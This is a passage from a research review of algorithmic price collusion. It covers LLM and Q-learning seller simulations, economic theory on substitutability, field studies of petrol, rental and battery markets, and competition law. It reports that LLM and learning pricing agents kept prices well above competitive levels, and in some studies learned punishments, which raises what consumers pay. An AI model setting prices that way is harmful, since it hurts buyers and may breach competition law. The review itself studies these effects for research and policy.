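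The gap lasted because the leader seldom responded. After round 30, when a rival had just undercut a seller, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers only 18%. With so little retaliation, Lee's high prices seem to come mainly from high opening prices and a tendency to leave a stable price alone. Four Gemini runs, for example, stayed at the opening price of 3.00, which the notes described as a stable cooperative equilibrium even though each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

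DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of rounds and Claude's in only 4%, yet markets of Claude sellers had much higher prices. Mentions of price wars may help explain how one model responds to different instructions, but they do not predict which model will price highest.

### Stronger models and other ways of using them

Newer, more capable models can also set high prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their duopoly experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, at a high level of reasoning. With the instruction about profitability, the average price was 1.79 and the average Δ about 0.43. Both were well above the competitive level, but profit was below the nearly full monopoly profit that GPT-4 had reached with the same instruction. The new experiment had only 21 runs and changed the memory design, so it is hard to say whether the stronger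 reasoning caused the difference.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also checked its main results on a recent closed-source model. Two patient sellers of the same kind again kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the sellers weakened this effect, although differences in model size alone mattered little. Telling the models to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, which is close to cost and below the competitive price.

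How a seller uses the model can matter as much as which model it is. *How language model agents reshape price competition* compares two ways of using a model in a market for identical goods. In the first, the model sees the full list of recent prices, including its rival's, and sets a new price each round. Two sellers using this method kept prices high. In the second, the model sees a summary of past results and chooses probabilities for different prices, which the seller then uses for 25 rounds. Two sellers using this method moved towards the competitive price. The second method also costs much less because the seller consults the model less often.

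Over a limited period, both arrangements earned more than standard learners such as Exp3. Those learners can take between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach competitive prices, and a language model can undercut them while they are still experimenting. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned.

Some pairings of different arrangements produced prices that never settled but still stayed above cost. One seller kept returning to a high price, and the other learned to charge slightly less. Occasionally the first seller briefly cut its price to win back buyers, then raised it again. A test that requires prices to become constant would miss this pattern, although buyers would be paying more than the competitive price throughout.

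## Varying substitutability, demand and the number of sellers

Most of the simulations described so far use the same market, with two or more equal sellers, steady logit demand and a differentiation parameter μ of 0.25. The high prices in these simulations would matter less if they disappeared when the goods became more alike, demand fluctuated or another seller entered. Long before anyone simulated pricing programs, economists found that closer substitutes can make collusion either easier or harder, depending on how buyers behave.

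### Two opposed effects

Closer substitutes make undercutting more tempting, because more buyers switch to the cheaper seller. They also make punishment more severe, because competition leaves the sellers with less profit. The threshold for the discount factor δ weighs the one-round gain from undercutting, πD − πM, against the loss in each later round of competition, πM − πN. In the standard logit duopoly the figures are:

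| μ | Gain from undercutting | Loss per round of punishment | Threshold δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.283 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.074 | 0.115 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.44 |

At μ = 0.1, for example, a seller whose rival charges the monopoly price of 1.87 maximizes its profit by charging 1.67. It then serves 85% of potential buyers and earns 0.569, compared with 0.383 if it also charged 1.87 and 0.100 under competition.

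As goods go from μ = 0.5 to identical, the gain from undercutting grows about fifteenfold and the loss from punishment about elevenfold. These effects nearly cancel, so the threshold changes little. It is lowest, at about 0.38, when μ is between 0.15 and 0.2. By this measure, collusion under logit demand is easiest to sustain when goods are moderately differentiated.

### Why the answer depends on the demand system

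Linear demand gives the opposite pattern. *Duopoly supergames with product differentiation* (Deneckere, 1983) compared sellers who set prices with sellers who set quantities. *Effects of product differentiation on collusive pricing* (Chang, 1991) reports that Deneckere found collusion between price setters to be hardest when goods are moderate substitutes. *Cartel stability and product differentiation* (Ross, 1992) found the same pattern.

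Lambertini's *Exogenous Product Differentiation and the Stability of Collusion* gives the formulas for Ross's model, where r runs from 0 for unrelated goods to 1 for identical ones. The formulas use discount rates, and one contains a misprint (the numerator 4(1 + r) should be 4(1 − r)). With the misprint corrected and the rates converted to discount factors, the threshold is 0.50 at r = 0, rises to about 0.61 near r = 0.78, and returns to 0.50 at r = 1. It peaks soon after r = 0.73, where an undercutter begins to take all of its rival's buyers. Beyond that point, closer substitutes add less and less to the gain from undercutting, while the punishment keeps getting harsher.

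The difference from logit comes largely from how much profit remains under competition. At r = 0.78, undercutting raises a seller's profit by 64%, and competitive profit is 59% of monopoly profit. In the logit market at μ = 0.1, undercutting raises profit by 49%, but competitive profit is 26% of monopoly profit. Logit sellers therefore gain less from undercutting and can lose more afterwards.

Chang used a third kind of demand, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1929. Buyers are spread evenly along a line, and each buys from one of two sellers on it. A buyer pays the price plus a cost that grows with the square of the distance to the seller, so sellers closer together offer closer substitutes. With this demand, the threshold rises steadily as the goods become more alike. Suppose production is free, a buyer will pay up to 2 in total, and the distance cost over the whole line is 1. Chang's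 formulas then give a threshold of 0.16 with the sellers at opposite ends, 0.39 with each a quarter of the way in, and almost 0.50 when they nearly meet in the middle.

Chang attributes the contrast with Deneckere to different assumptions about buyers. Buyers in the Hotelling model have varied tastes, while Deneckere's demand formula describes a single representative buyer who likes variety. Chang also finds that sellers too impatient to sustain the monopoly price can still sustain a lower collusive price, which falls as the goods become closer substitutes.

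The effect of substitutability on collusion also depends on whether sellers choose prices or quantities, and on how their products differ. Tyagi (1999), in *On the relationship between product substitutability and tacit collusion*, studied sellers who choose quantities. Closer substitutes make collusion harder if demand is linear or concave, but may make it harder or easier if demand is convex. Calvano and colleagues cite Tyagi to show that the effect is ambiguous, although the sellers in their own model set prices. Häckner (1994), in *Collusive Pricing in Markets for Vertically Differentiated Products*, studied goods that differ in quality, so that all buyers agree which is better. Collusion is easier when these goods are more similar.

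*On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution* (Escrihuela-Villar, 2026) concludes that closer substitutes always make collusion harder when demand has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. Its calculations for price setters are doubtful because they set the competitive price at cσ/(σ − 1), where c is the cost per unit. That price is correct for a seller too small to affect the group's price level, but too low for one of only two sellers. The resulting thresholds approach 1 as the goods become nearly identical, whereas the correct limit for two sellers is 1/2.

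The formulas given earlier for this kind of demand allow a better calculation, with the elasticity between the group and everything else, η, fixed at 1.5. The threshold is then 0.53 at σ = 2, 0.56 at both σ = 4 and σ = 10, and 0.50 in the limit of identical goods. Like the threshold under linear demand, it rises and then falls. Escrihuela-Villar's exercise changes η along with σ, so the two calculations are not directly comparable, but closer substitutes do not always hinder collusion.

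### Learning sellers with closer substitutes

The standard experiment sets δ at 0.95, far above every threshold in the logit table, so a threat of permanent competition would support the monopoly price at any μ. Much shorter punishments would also be enough. At μ = 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5, an undercutter loses more from a single round at the competitive price than it gained by undercutting, and two rounds are enough for identical goods. Since monopoly pricing is sustainable throughout, any change in Δ with μ in these simulations must come from what the programs learn.

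Calvano and colleagues raised μ to 0.5 and lowered it to 0. The profit gain Δ fell slightly as the goods became more alike, but it was still above 77% for perfect substitutes, compared with 85% at the baseline.

Rounding on the price grid cannot explain a figure that high. With identical goods, a cost of 1 and buyers who pay up to 2, the two lowest of the 15 listed prices above cost are about 1.07 and 1.16. Two sellers could both charge 1.16 without colluding, since undercutting to 1.07 would double a seller's sales but more than halve its margin. That would give a Δ of 16%. The experiments in the 2023 reply by Calvano and colleagues, which also used identical goods, support the result.

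Calvano and colleagues do not explain the slight decline in Δ. One possible cause is the spacing of the available prices. These prices span the gap between p^N and p^M, which widens as μ falls. Neighbouring prices are 0.033 apart at μ = 0.5 and 0.086 apart for identical goods, so the programs have the least precise control over price when buyers are most sensitive to it. An experiment that changed μ but kept the spacing fixed could show whether this matters.

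Nisan and Zerah's convergence theorem, described earlier, doesn't depend on a particular value of μ, so two domination-avoiding programs end up near the competitive price however similar the goods are. The competitive price is lower when the goods are closer substitutes, so buyers then benefit more from convergence.

Oblivious sellers, which estimate demand without their rivals' prices, respond differently. In the earlier example with demand q = 10 − 2p + r, where r is now the rival's price, a correlation of 0.5 between the sellers' past prices led to a price of 4, or 20% above the competitive price of 3.33. Changing the formula to q = 10 − 4p + 3r makes the goods closer substitutes and leaves the monopoly price at 5. The same correlation then leads to a price of 2.86, which is 43% above the competitive price of 2. Δ falls from 0.64 to 0.49, even though each seller's extra profit over competition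 rises from 1.8 to 4.4. This calculation holds the correlation fixed, but in practice the correlation might change with substitutability, because sellers' prices respond more strongly to each other when the goods are more alike.

Researchers have hardly tested learning sellers under constant-elasticity demand. The main simulations use logit, linear or Hotelling demand, or identical goods. Deng and colleagues compared several kinds of market but kept μ at 0.25 in their logit version. The two-layer version of constant-elasticity demand would allow a cleaner experiment, because its σ changes only the competitive price.

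### More sellers

Adding sellers makes collusion harder in theory, since each one has more buyers to gain by undercutting. It also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because a program that remembers every seller's last price needs a much larger table. The Δ values below come from Calvano and colleagues:

| Sellers | Threshold δ | Table entries per program | Random trials per entry | Average Δ |
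|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 3,375 | about 20 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 50,625 | about 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 759,375 | about 0.05 | 56% |

All three thresholds are well below 0.95, so the monopoly price remains sustainable with four sellers. But the programs explored far less relative to the size of their tables. With four sellers, training would have to last many times longer for random exploration to reach most entries. When Calvano and colleagues made exploration fade more slowly for three sellers and lowered the learning rate to match, Δ rose to about 75%. Roughly half of the drop from two sellers to three therefore came from these settings.

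Forced price cuts still set off price wars in the larger markets, which lasted longer and were generally harsher than those with two sellers. This suggests that poor learning alone did not cause the high prices, though the four-seller result is less reliable than the others because those sellers explored so little.

### Sellers with different costs

Economists usually expect differences between sellers to hinder collusion, because the sellers have to agree on a division of the profit as well as a price level. Calvano and colleagues kept the first seller's cost at 1 and lowered the second's:

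| Second seller's cost | Its market share under competition | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 71% |

They argue that the programs had little difficulty coordinating, and that much of the decline comes from how the programs shared the gains. To maximise joint profit, the low-cost seller would have to serve more of the market than under competition, and the high-cost seller would give up sales for nothing in return. The programs instead settled on prices that favoured the high-cost seller. When the second seller's cost was 0.25, the ratio of collusive to competitive profit was 44% higher for the first seller than for the second. An outcome that both sellers will accept may therefore have a Δ well below 1 even if they coordinate perfectly. Differences in the quality of the goods had a similar effect.

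### Fluctuating demand and changing competitors

Calvano and colleagues also let the appeal of the outside good, a_0, vary at random among three equally likely values. The current value was not available to the programs when they set their prices. With values of −0.15, 0 and 0.15, Δ fell from 85% to 80%, and with −0.25, 0 and 0.25 it fell to 70%. With the larger swings, if both sellers charge 1.78, a bad round reduces each one's sales by 23% and a good round raises them by 12%.

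The programs could still see each other's past prices, so they could distinguish weak demand from a price cut. Calvano and colleagues removed this information in a 2021 study of sellers who choose quantities. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* reports that those programs still colluded and used temporary price wars when the market price was unexpectedly low. These wars discourage cheating but also break out when no seller has cheated.

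*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* tests sellers of identical goods that see whether demand is high or low, each equally likely, before setting a price. Patient sellers mostly charged the same price at both levels, although theory predicts a higher price when demand is high. A price cut led to a long period of low prices, often at the competitive level, and then a sudden return to the old price, whereas the return was gradual in the standard experiment.

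Less patient programs lowered their prices when demand was high. They gave up almost all collusive profit at those times but still earned considerably more than with a constant price. An investigator who saw prices fall in a boom might mistake this collusion for healthy competition. The pattern depended on both programs seeing demand. When only one did, the other treated its low prices during high demand as cheating, and the resulting price wars kept prices low at both levels of demand.

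Entry and exit weakened collusion more than any other change Calvano and colleagues tried. In one version, a third seller joined and left a duopoly at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. In another, a second seller joined and left a monopolist. Δ fell below 60%, fewer than 10% of sessions ended in equilibrium, and a sizeable fraction of forced price cuts were profitable because the punishments were mild. Prices were still clearly above the competitive level, but the evidence that the threat of punishment sustained them is much weaker than in the stable duopoly. The programs also had larger tables to learn, so more training might have strengthened the punishments.

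*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) studies sellers of goods such as airline tickets, who have limited stock and a deadline. With logit demand, two deep learning methods, PPO and DQN, both learned to collude over many repeated sales periods and used rewards and punishments within them. The programs became competitive when the targets they learned from were deliberately made unstable. In theory, a fixed deadline rules out collusion between perfectly rational sellers. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, so sellers should compete then, which removes the threat of punishment in the round before, and so on back to the start. Learning programs need not reason backwards from the deadline, so this argument may not apply to them.

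Calvano and colleagues tested their changes one at a time and did not test lasting changes in one seller's costs or demand. Such changes could make collusion harder, because a rival would have to work out whether the seller cut its price in response to the change or to cheat.

### Logit, Hotelling and linear markets compared

Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion*, ran four kinds of pricing program in three duopolies, with steady demand and with random changes that differed between the sellers and could persist. For two Q-learning programs with steady demand, the results were:

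| Demand | Monopoly profit compared with competitive profit | Average Δ | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 51% higher | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Hotelling | 25% higher | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 2% higher | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Sravon and colleagues conclude that the form of demand shapes collusion more than the choice of algorithm. They attribute the result under linear demand to buyers' strong response to prices, arguing that sellers who raise prices lose so many sales that they gain little profit. But if both sellers had steadily charged the average price in that market, Δ would have been about 0.74. The reported Δ of 0.04 corresponds to a profit only 1.4% below the profit at that steady price. Variation in prices between rounds, sellers or runs could account for such a small loss, and Δ magnifies it because the two benchmark profits are so close.

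The same problem affects their other linear results. In a match between two deep learning programs, one had a Δ of −13.45, although its profit was only 28% below the competitive level. When demand fluctuated strongly and persistently, Δ for the Q-learning sellers rose from 0.04 to 1.31, but their profit rose by less than 3%.

In the logit market, the same fluctuations lowered Δ from 0.36 to −2.99, although the average price barely moved, from 1.63 to 1.66. The competitive price, which Sravon and colleagues recalculated to allow for fluctuating demand, rose from 1.47 to 1.91, above what the programs were charging. This may show that the programs failed to adapt, but it gives little information about whether fluctuations break up a collusive arrangement.

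The runs were also too short to show what trained Q-learning programs would do. They lasted 10,000 rounds, compared with hundreds of thousands in the standard experiment. The results come from the last 1,000 rounds, when the Q-learning programs were still choosing random prices about a quarter of the time. Two sellers choosing entirely at random from the standard list of prices would have a Δ of about 0.5, so 0.36 in the logit market is weak evidence of collusion. The comparison still shows how much the interpretation of Δ depends on the gap between the benchmarks.

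### The money at stake

Sellers gain less from colluding when their goods are less alike, so the same Δ represents less extra profit and less harm. So although Calvano and colleagues found a slightly lower Δ for closer substitutes, the harm from collusion is much larger. A Δ of 85% at μ = 0.25 and a Δ of 77% with identical goods both correspond to a common price of about 1.77, but the competitive price is 1.47 in the first market and 1.00 in the second. Each seller's extra profit is about four times as large with identical goods, and the loss per potential buyer is 0.77 instead of 0.27. Lambertini reports a similar result for linear demand, with collusion harming society more when the goods are closer substitutes.

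The amount at stake may also affect whether firms try to collude at all. Klein and Schinkel's *Cartel Stability by a Margin* assumes that firms collude only if the gain is large enough to cover the costs and risks. Under this assumption, closer substitutes make cartels more stable, which removes the ambiguity in the classical theory. The argument is about firms that decide to collude, which a learning program does not do. But the program's owner decides how much to spend on training and exploration, and has less reason to spend much when the goods are very different.

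## Checking the simulations against real markets and human sellers

A researcher running a simulation can read both sellers' pricing rules, force a price cut and compare prices with known benchmarks. An outsider studying a real market can usually collect prices and sometimes sales data, but can almost never inspect the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out that even the adoption of new pricing software is rarely public.

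Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, cites work by Calzolari and Hanspach on the pricing tools that independent vendors offer to sellers on platforms such as Amazon. Vendors advertise about 27% of the tools as self-learning, and 44% of the providers use simpler methods such as fixed rules. Researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba have also described a pricing system that uses a form of Q-learning. Learning programs are therefore in commercial use, but the researchers in the main field studies did not have access to the code of any of them.

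### What prices alone can reveal

Suppose an investigator knows that each of two sellers faces the demand q = 10 − 2p + r from the earlier examples, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and sees both charging 5. That is the monopoly price if costs are zero, but the competitive price if each unit costs 2.50 to supply. Costs are usually private, so the investigator can't tell from the price alone which it is.

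A change in demand can distinguish competing sellers with a cost of 2.50 from sellers with zero costs who maximise their joint profit. If the 10 in the demand formula rises to 12 and costs stay the same, the competing sellers would raise their price to 5.67, while the sellers maximising joint profit would raise it to 6. Economists call this kind of comparison a conduct test, because it shows which assumption about the sellers' conduct fits the data better.

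Even a perfect conduct test can't show why sellers charge the prices they do. Two oblivious sellers whose past prices had always moved together would also charge 5 at the first level of demand and 6 at the second, without any threat of punishment. Two sellers whose shared software was built to maximise their joint profit would do the same.

### German petrol stations

German petrol prices are unusually easy to study because a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, provides station-level data. Pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, describe the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The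 researchers tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly its price reacted to crude oil shocks and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters may support or subsidise the software. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets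 where no station adopted, while the description of a later MSI webinar by Ershov (2024) gives 30%.

Better demand forecasts are an unlikely explanation, because they should also help a station with no local competitor, or one whose rival has no software. Fast price matching is harder to rule out. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this pattern to punishment and price matching, and a fixed rule could produce it without learning. Shared data are another possible explanation, since the researchers could not see which product a station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a single developer, a2i Systems, so some local rivals may well have had the same supplier.

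The study's weakest point is that it infers adoption from behaviour. A station that has always matched its neighbour's price will change its own more often if the neighbour does, and could then be mistaken for an adopter. The brand-based estimate reduces this problem, but it could still be wrong if headquarters changed their general pricing policy when they introduced the software.

The timing is also ambiguous. According to Frick, margins rose gradually over a couple of years, with prices changing about once an hour. Two years of hourly pricing is about 17,500 rounds, far fewer than the 850,000 that Q-learning needed on average in the standard experiment and fewer than the 50,000 in Frick's own simulations. The petrol software didn't have to learn entirely from live pricing, because its developers say that it trains on historical data first. But Frick also notes that Byrne and de Roos (2019)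 found a similar timescale for collusion between people, so a slow rise in margins doesn't specifically indicate machine learning.

### Sellers that reprice faster than their rivals

Brown and MacKay (2023) used evidence from online drug retailers to study sellers that can change their prices at different speeds. According to Lee's summary, prices rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology.

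The demand formula above shows how this can happen. With zero costs, the competitive price is 3.33 and each seller earns 22.2. Suppose one seller sets its price once a week, while the other can respond within minutes and always picks the most profitable price at that moment. If the slow seller anticipates this, its best price is 3.57 and the fast seller responds with 3.39, both above the competitive price. The slow seller then earns 22.3 and the fast one 23.0. If the fast seller instead uses a rule that copies the slow seller's price, the slow seller does best by charging the monopoly price of 5.

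The fast seller needs only its rival's public price for this, and the slow seller needs to understand how the fast one will react. Neither needs a learning program, better forecasts or shared data. Comparing fast and slow retailers in the field also has a weakness, because retailers choose how often to reprice, and the fast ones may have different costs or customers.

According to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), Musolff (2022) found that repricing software on Amazon followed Edgeworth cycles, which led competitors to raise their prices. If one seller raises its price from 10 to 14 and the other always charges a cent less than its cheapest rival, the other will move to 13.99, and both will earn more until undercutting brings prices back down.

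A simple rule that reacts to public prices would create such cycles, while forecasting would not obviously do so. Werner writes that a manager sets the rules in these tools, and Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) note in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that repricers typically cannot learn. But Klein's Q-learning programs reached similar cycles on their own, so someone who saw only the prices could not tell whether a person or a program had come up with the strategy.

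*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* reports evidence that prices might be lower when algorithms bid for advertising as well as set prices.

### Rental software in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim had better information about adoption. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which managers of American apartment buildings had bought pricing software. They combined this with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end of that period, about a quarter of the buildings used such software. Nearly all of it was RealPage's YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in 2017. Both products later led to lawsuits.

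The software could raise rents by responding faster to the market or by coordinating landlords. In a recession, a responsive landlord would lower rents and fill more apartments, but a coordinated one would keep rents up and accept more vacancies. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and higher occupancy than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and lower occupancy. This is strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive to the market, which can benefit tenants in a downturn.

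Calder-Wang and Kim also found evidence of coordination. Where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same product, users charged higher rents and had more vacancies, whereas responsive pricing alone would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. The number of neighbours using the other product had no statistically significant effect. Rising costs in the same neighbourhoods could produce a similar pattern, so they estimated renters' demand in ten cities and ran a conduct test. Before the merger, a model in which users of the same product maximised their joint profit fitted the data better than one in which each maximised its own. They found no significant evidence of coordination between YieldStar and LRO users, and the test for the merged company was inconclusive.

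They estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent of 4.2 million apartments in 2019, or about $1.3 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, estimated the effect of coordination at $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, as the National Low Income Housing Coalition reports in *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs of Pricing*. These totals imply roughly similar numbers of apartments, so the estimates differ mainly in the effect per apartment. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose work appears in an article from PYMNTS, argue that the lower figure makes sense because nearly full buildings have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so landlords have less to gain from coordinating.

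The main weakness is that Calder-Wang and Kim could not see how the software calculated rents. They say they cannot explain how the coordination arises and did not detect an act of coordination. Price matching seems unlikely, since RealPage says that its software does not base rents on those of comparable buildings. Shared data are a more serious alternative explanation. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that pooling information can change prices even when each landlord maximises only its own profit, and propose a model to separate this effect from collusion. Baek and colleagues' simulation of the Boston rental market shows that independent programs can also produce high rents by ignoring each other. A theory based on programs ignoring each other would still have to explain why the effect in the field data stopped at the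 boundary between two products.

### Batteries that share bidding software

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), a recent study from Australia, comes closer to observing the decisions themselves. It examines large batteries that store electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Owners set general goals, and software submits the bids in ten price bands. Researchers can follow these bids at five-minute intervals. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity for which Eschenbaum could identify a provider.

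Eschenbaum changes one battery's bid and recalculates the market price and every battery's profit under the market's own rules. This doesn't require estimating a demand curve, because electricity users barely react to prices from one moment to the next. In the evening peak, batteries often held back power that they could have sold profitably, even after allowing for the value of keeping it for later. The bids made more sense if the software also gave weight to the profits of other firms' batteries that used the same product. A weight of 0 would mean that those profits didn't count, and a weight of 1 that they counted as much as the owner's.

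The estimated weight was close to 1 when a provider controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. There was no sign of the effect below 30%. Above 70%, a single owner held most of the provider's capacity, leaving too little data for the test. Eschenbaum estimates that the effect cost consumers about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids would have stayed the same.

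Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups from batteries with different providers, matched by number and size. None of them explained the bids as well as the real groups did. The apparent coordination was concentrated in bids submitted within 15 minutes of delivery, when forecasts are accurate, so it is less likely to come from a forecasting error shared by all users of a product. Shared information mattered in other ways. After a reform in July 2025 made more data on stored energy public, batteries responded better to shortages, and bids from the same provider moved more closely together.

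This is the most direct field evidence that shared software can weaken competition between separate owners. But Eschenbaum infers this by ruling out other explanations, without seeing the software's objective. The result also covers only two providers and a good that is identical for all sellers, and it doesn't show whether the software learned to bid this way or its developers designed it to.

### How close the field evidence comes to learned punishment

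The German study is the only one of these with direct evidence on how adopters respond to price cuts. It shows that rivals answered cuts faster after adoption. It does not show that a cut would have lost the seller money overall, which the simulations tested by forcing price cuts, and it cannot show that the software learned the response. The rental and battery studies test whether sellers take each other's profits into account, but software that calculated jointly profitable prices from the start would pass that test without punishing anyone. On Amazon, the strategies that Musolff documents could come from rules that managers wrote.

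No field study has shown that pricing programs learned on their own to punish rivals' price cuts. Showing this would require a record of how a program's responses changed during training, or at least price cuts that a seller made at random times, so that rivals' reactions could not be responses to another change in the market.

### People and algorithms in the same market

High prices between algorithms would matter less if people in the same market colluded just as much. Werner tested this with two or three sellers of identical goods. Production was free, 60 simulated buyers would each pay up to 4, and sellers could charge any whole number from 0 to 5. The monopoly price was 4, and Werner used 1 as the competitive price. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round, to match the programs' discount factor of 0.95. People played three games, with different human opponents each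 time. When they faced an algorithm, it had finished its training and no longer learned. The average market prices were:

| | No algorithms | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two sellers** | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| **Three sellers** | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm made no significant difference, but replacing both raised the price almost to the monopoly level. Werner compares this to the German result, where margins rose only if both stations adopted software. The benchmark of 1 understates the gap between people and algorithms, because two sellers can also charge 2 without colluding. The price list is so coarse that 2 is only two steps above cost. The two people therefore priced only about half a unit above a level that needs no collusion, while the two algorithms priced almost two units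 above it.

The results for three sellers are less clear. One algorithm selling alongside two people seems to have lowered the price, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). With practice, three human sellers raised their average price from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, when it did not differ significantly from the price set by three algorithms.

Werner inspected the algorithms' strategies and found that the learned punishments made undercutting unprofitable in 81.4% of the simulations with two algorithms and 62.7% of those with three. The algorithm that played against people used the one-round punishment described earlier, charging 1 after any departure from 4 and returning to 4 once everyone had charged 1. With two sellers, undercutting from 4 to 3 raises a seller's profit from 120 to 180 for one round and lowers it to 30 in the next, so the loss of 90 outweighs the gain of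 60. With three sellers, the same cut raises profit from 80 to 180 and then lowers it to 20, so undercutting is profitable. The price of 4 is also harder to restore in a mixed market with two people, because both must charge 1 in the same round before the algorithm returns to 4.

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that people usually cooperate more than Q-learning programs. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 25 if neither cooperates and 32, 40 or 48 if both do. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 and leaves the other with 12. They tested each of the three rewards for mutual cooperation with four discount factors. People cooperated more in all twelve combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Human cooperation rates reached about 90% in the most favourable conditions, while the programs'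 rates never exceeded 60%.

Exploration and the size of the reward may explain part of the conflict with Werner's results. When Kasberger and colleagues raised random exploration from 20 to 1,000 trials per table entry, the programs cooperated slightly more than people in the two combinations with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48. People still cooperated more in the other ten. In Werner's main two-seller simulations, exploration faded 400 times more slowly than in the standard experiment. The reward for cooperating was also larger, since charging 4 instead of 1 quadrupled each seller's profit, while cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma less than doubled it. But exploration is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Werner reports similar results with other settings.

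People and programs also punished differently. People mostly used tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last action, or grim trigger, which punishes permanently. Programs that always trained with the same partner almost never learned grim trigger and often learned to punish for one round, as Werner's programs did. But when the researchers kept changing the programs' partners during training, grim trigger became common. The form of a punishment therefore doesn't reliably distinguish software from people. For example, German petrol stations' immediate matching of price cuts resembles tit-for-tat, which both people and programs used in these experiments.

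## Judging the conduct under competition law

American and European competition law both prohibit agreements to keep prices up but generally allow high prices that each seller chose alone. Legality therefore depends on how the sellers came to charge those prices, whereas the field studies measure how far prices rose. Two markets with the same profit gain Δ can have opposite legal outcomes.

Four kinds of conduct need separate treatment. People may agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. Rivals may buy pricing software from the same supplier. A seller may write a fixed rule that follows its rivals' prices. Finally, programs that share nothing may learn on their own to keep prices high.

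### Agreements and concerted practices

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit described such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The agreement need not be written, and a claimant can prove it with circumstantial evidence.

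An agreement between competitors to fix prices is automatically illegal (a *per se* violation). Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Which rule applies therefore depends largely on whether the agreement is between competitors or only between a seller and its supplier.

Similar prices alone do not prove an agreement, since each seller may be watching the others. Claimants also need further evidence, known as "plus factors". The Third Circuit lists a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. It adds that the first two may prove little in a market with few sellers, where each hesitates to cut its price because the others would notice and respond. Economists call this behavior tacit collusion, and even good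 evidence of it may not prove an agreement.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices". In its *Dyestuffs* judgment of 1972, the European Court of Justice defined these as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. The concept covers one firm telling another what it plans to charge, for example, but it still requires direct or indirect contact between firms. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the court confirmed that firms are free to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

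| Conduct | What a claimant has to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a human agreement | The agreement | Unlawful |
| Rivals use one supplier's software | That the rivals knowingly coordinated through the supplier | Depends on the facts |
| A fixed rule follows rivals' prices | An agreement or contact behind the rule | Usually lawful if the seller adopted it alone |
| Separate programs learn to keep prices high | An agreement or contact between the sellers | Probably lawful |

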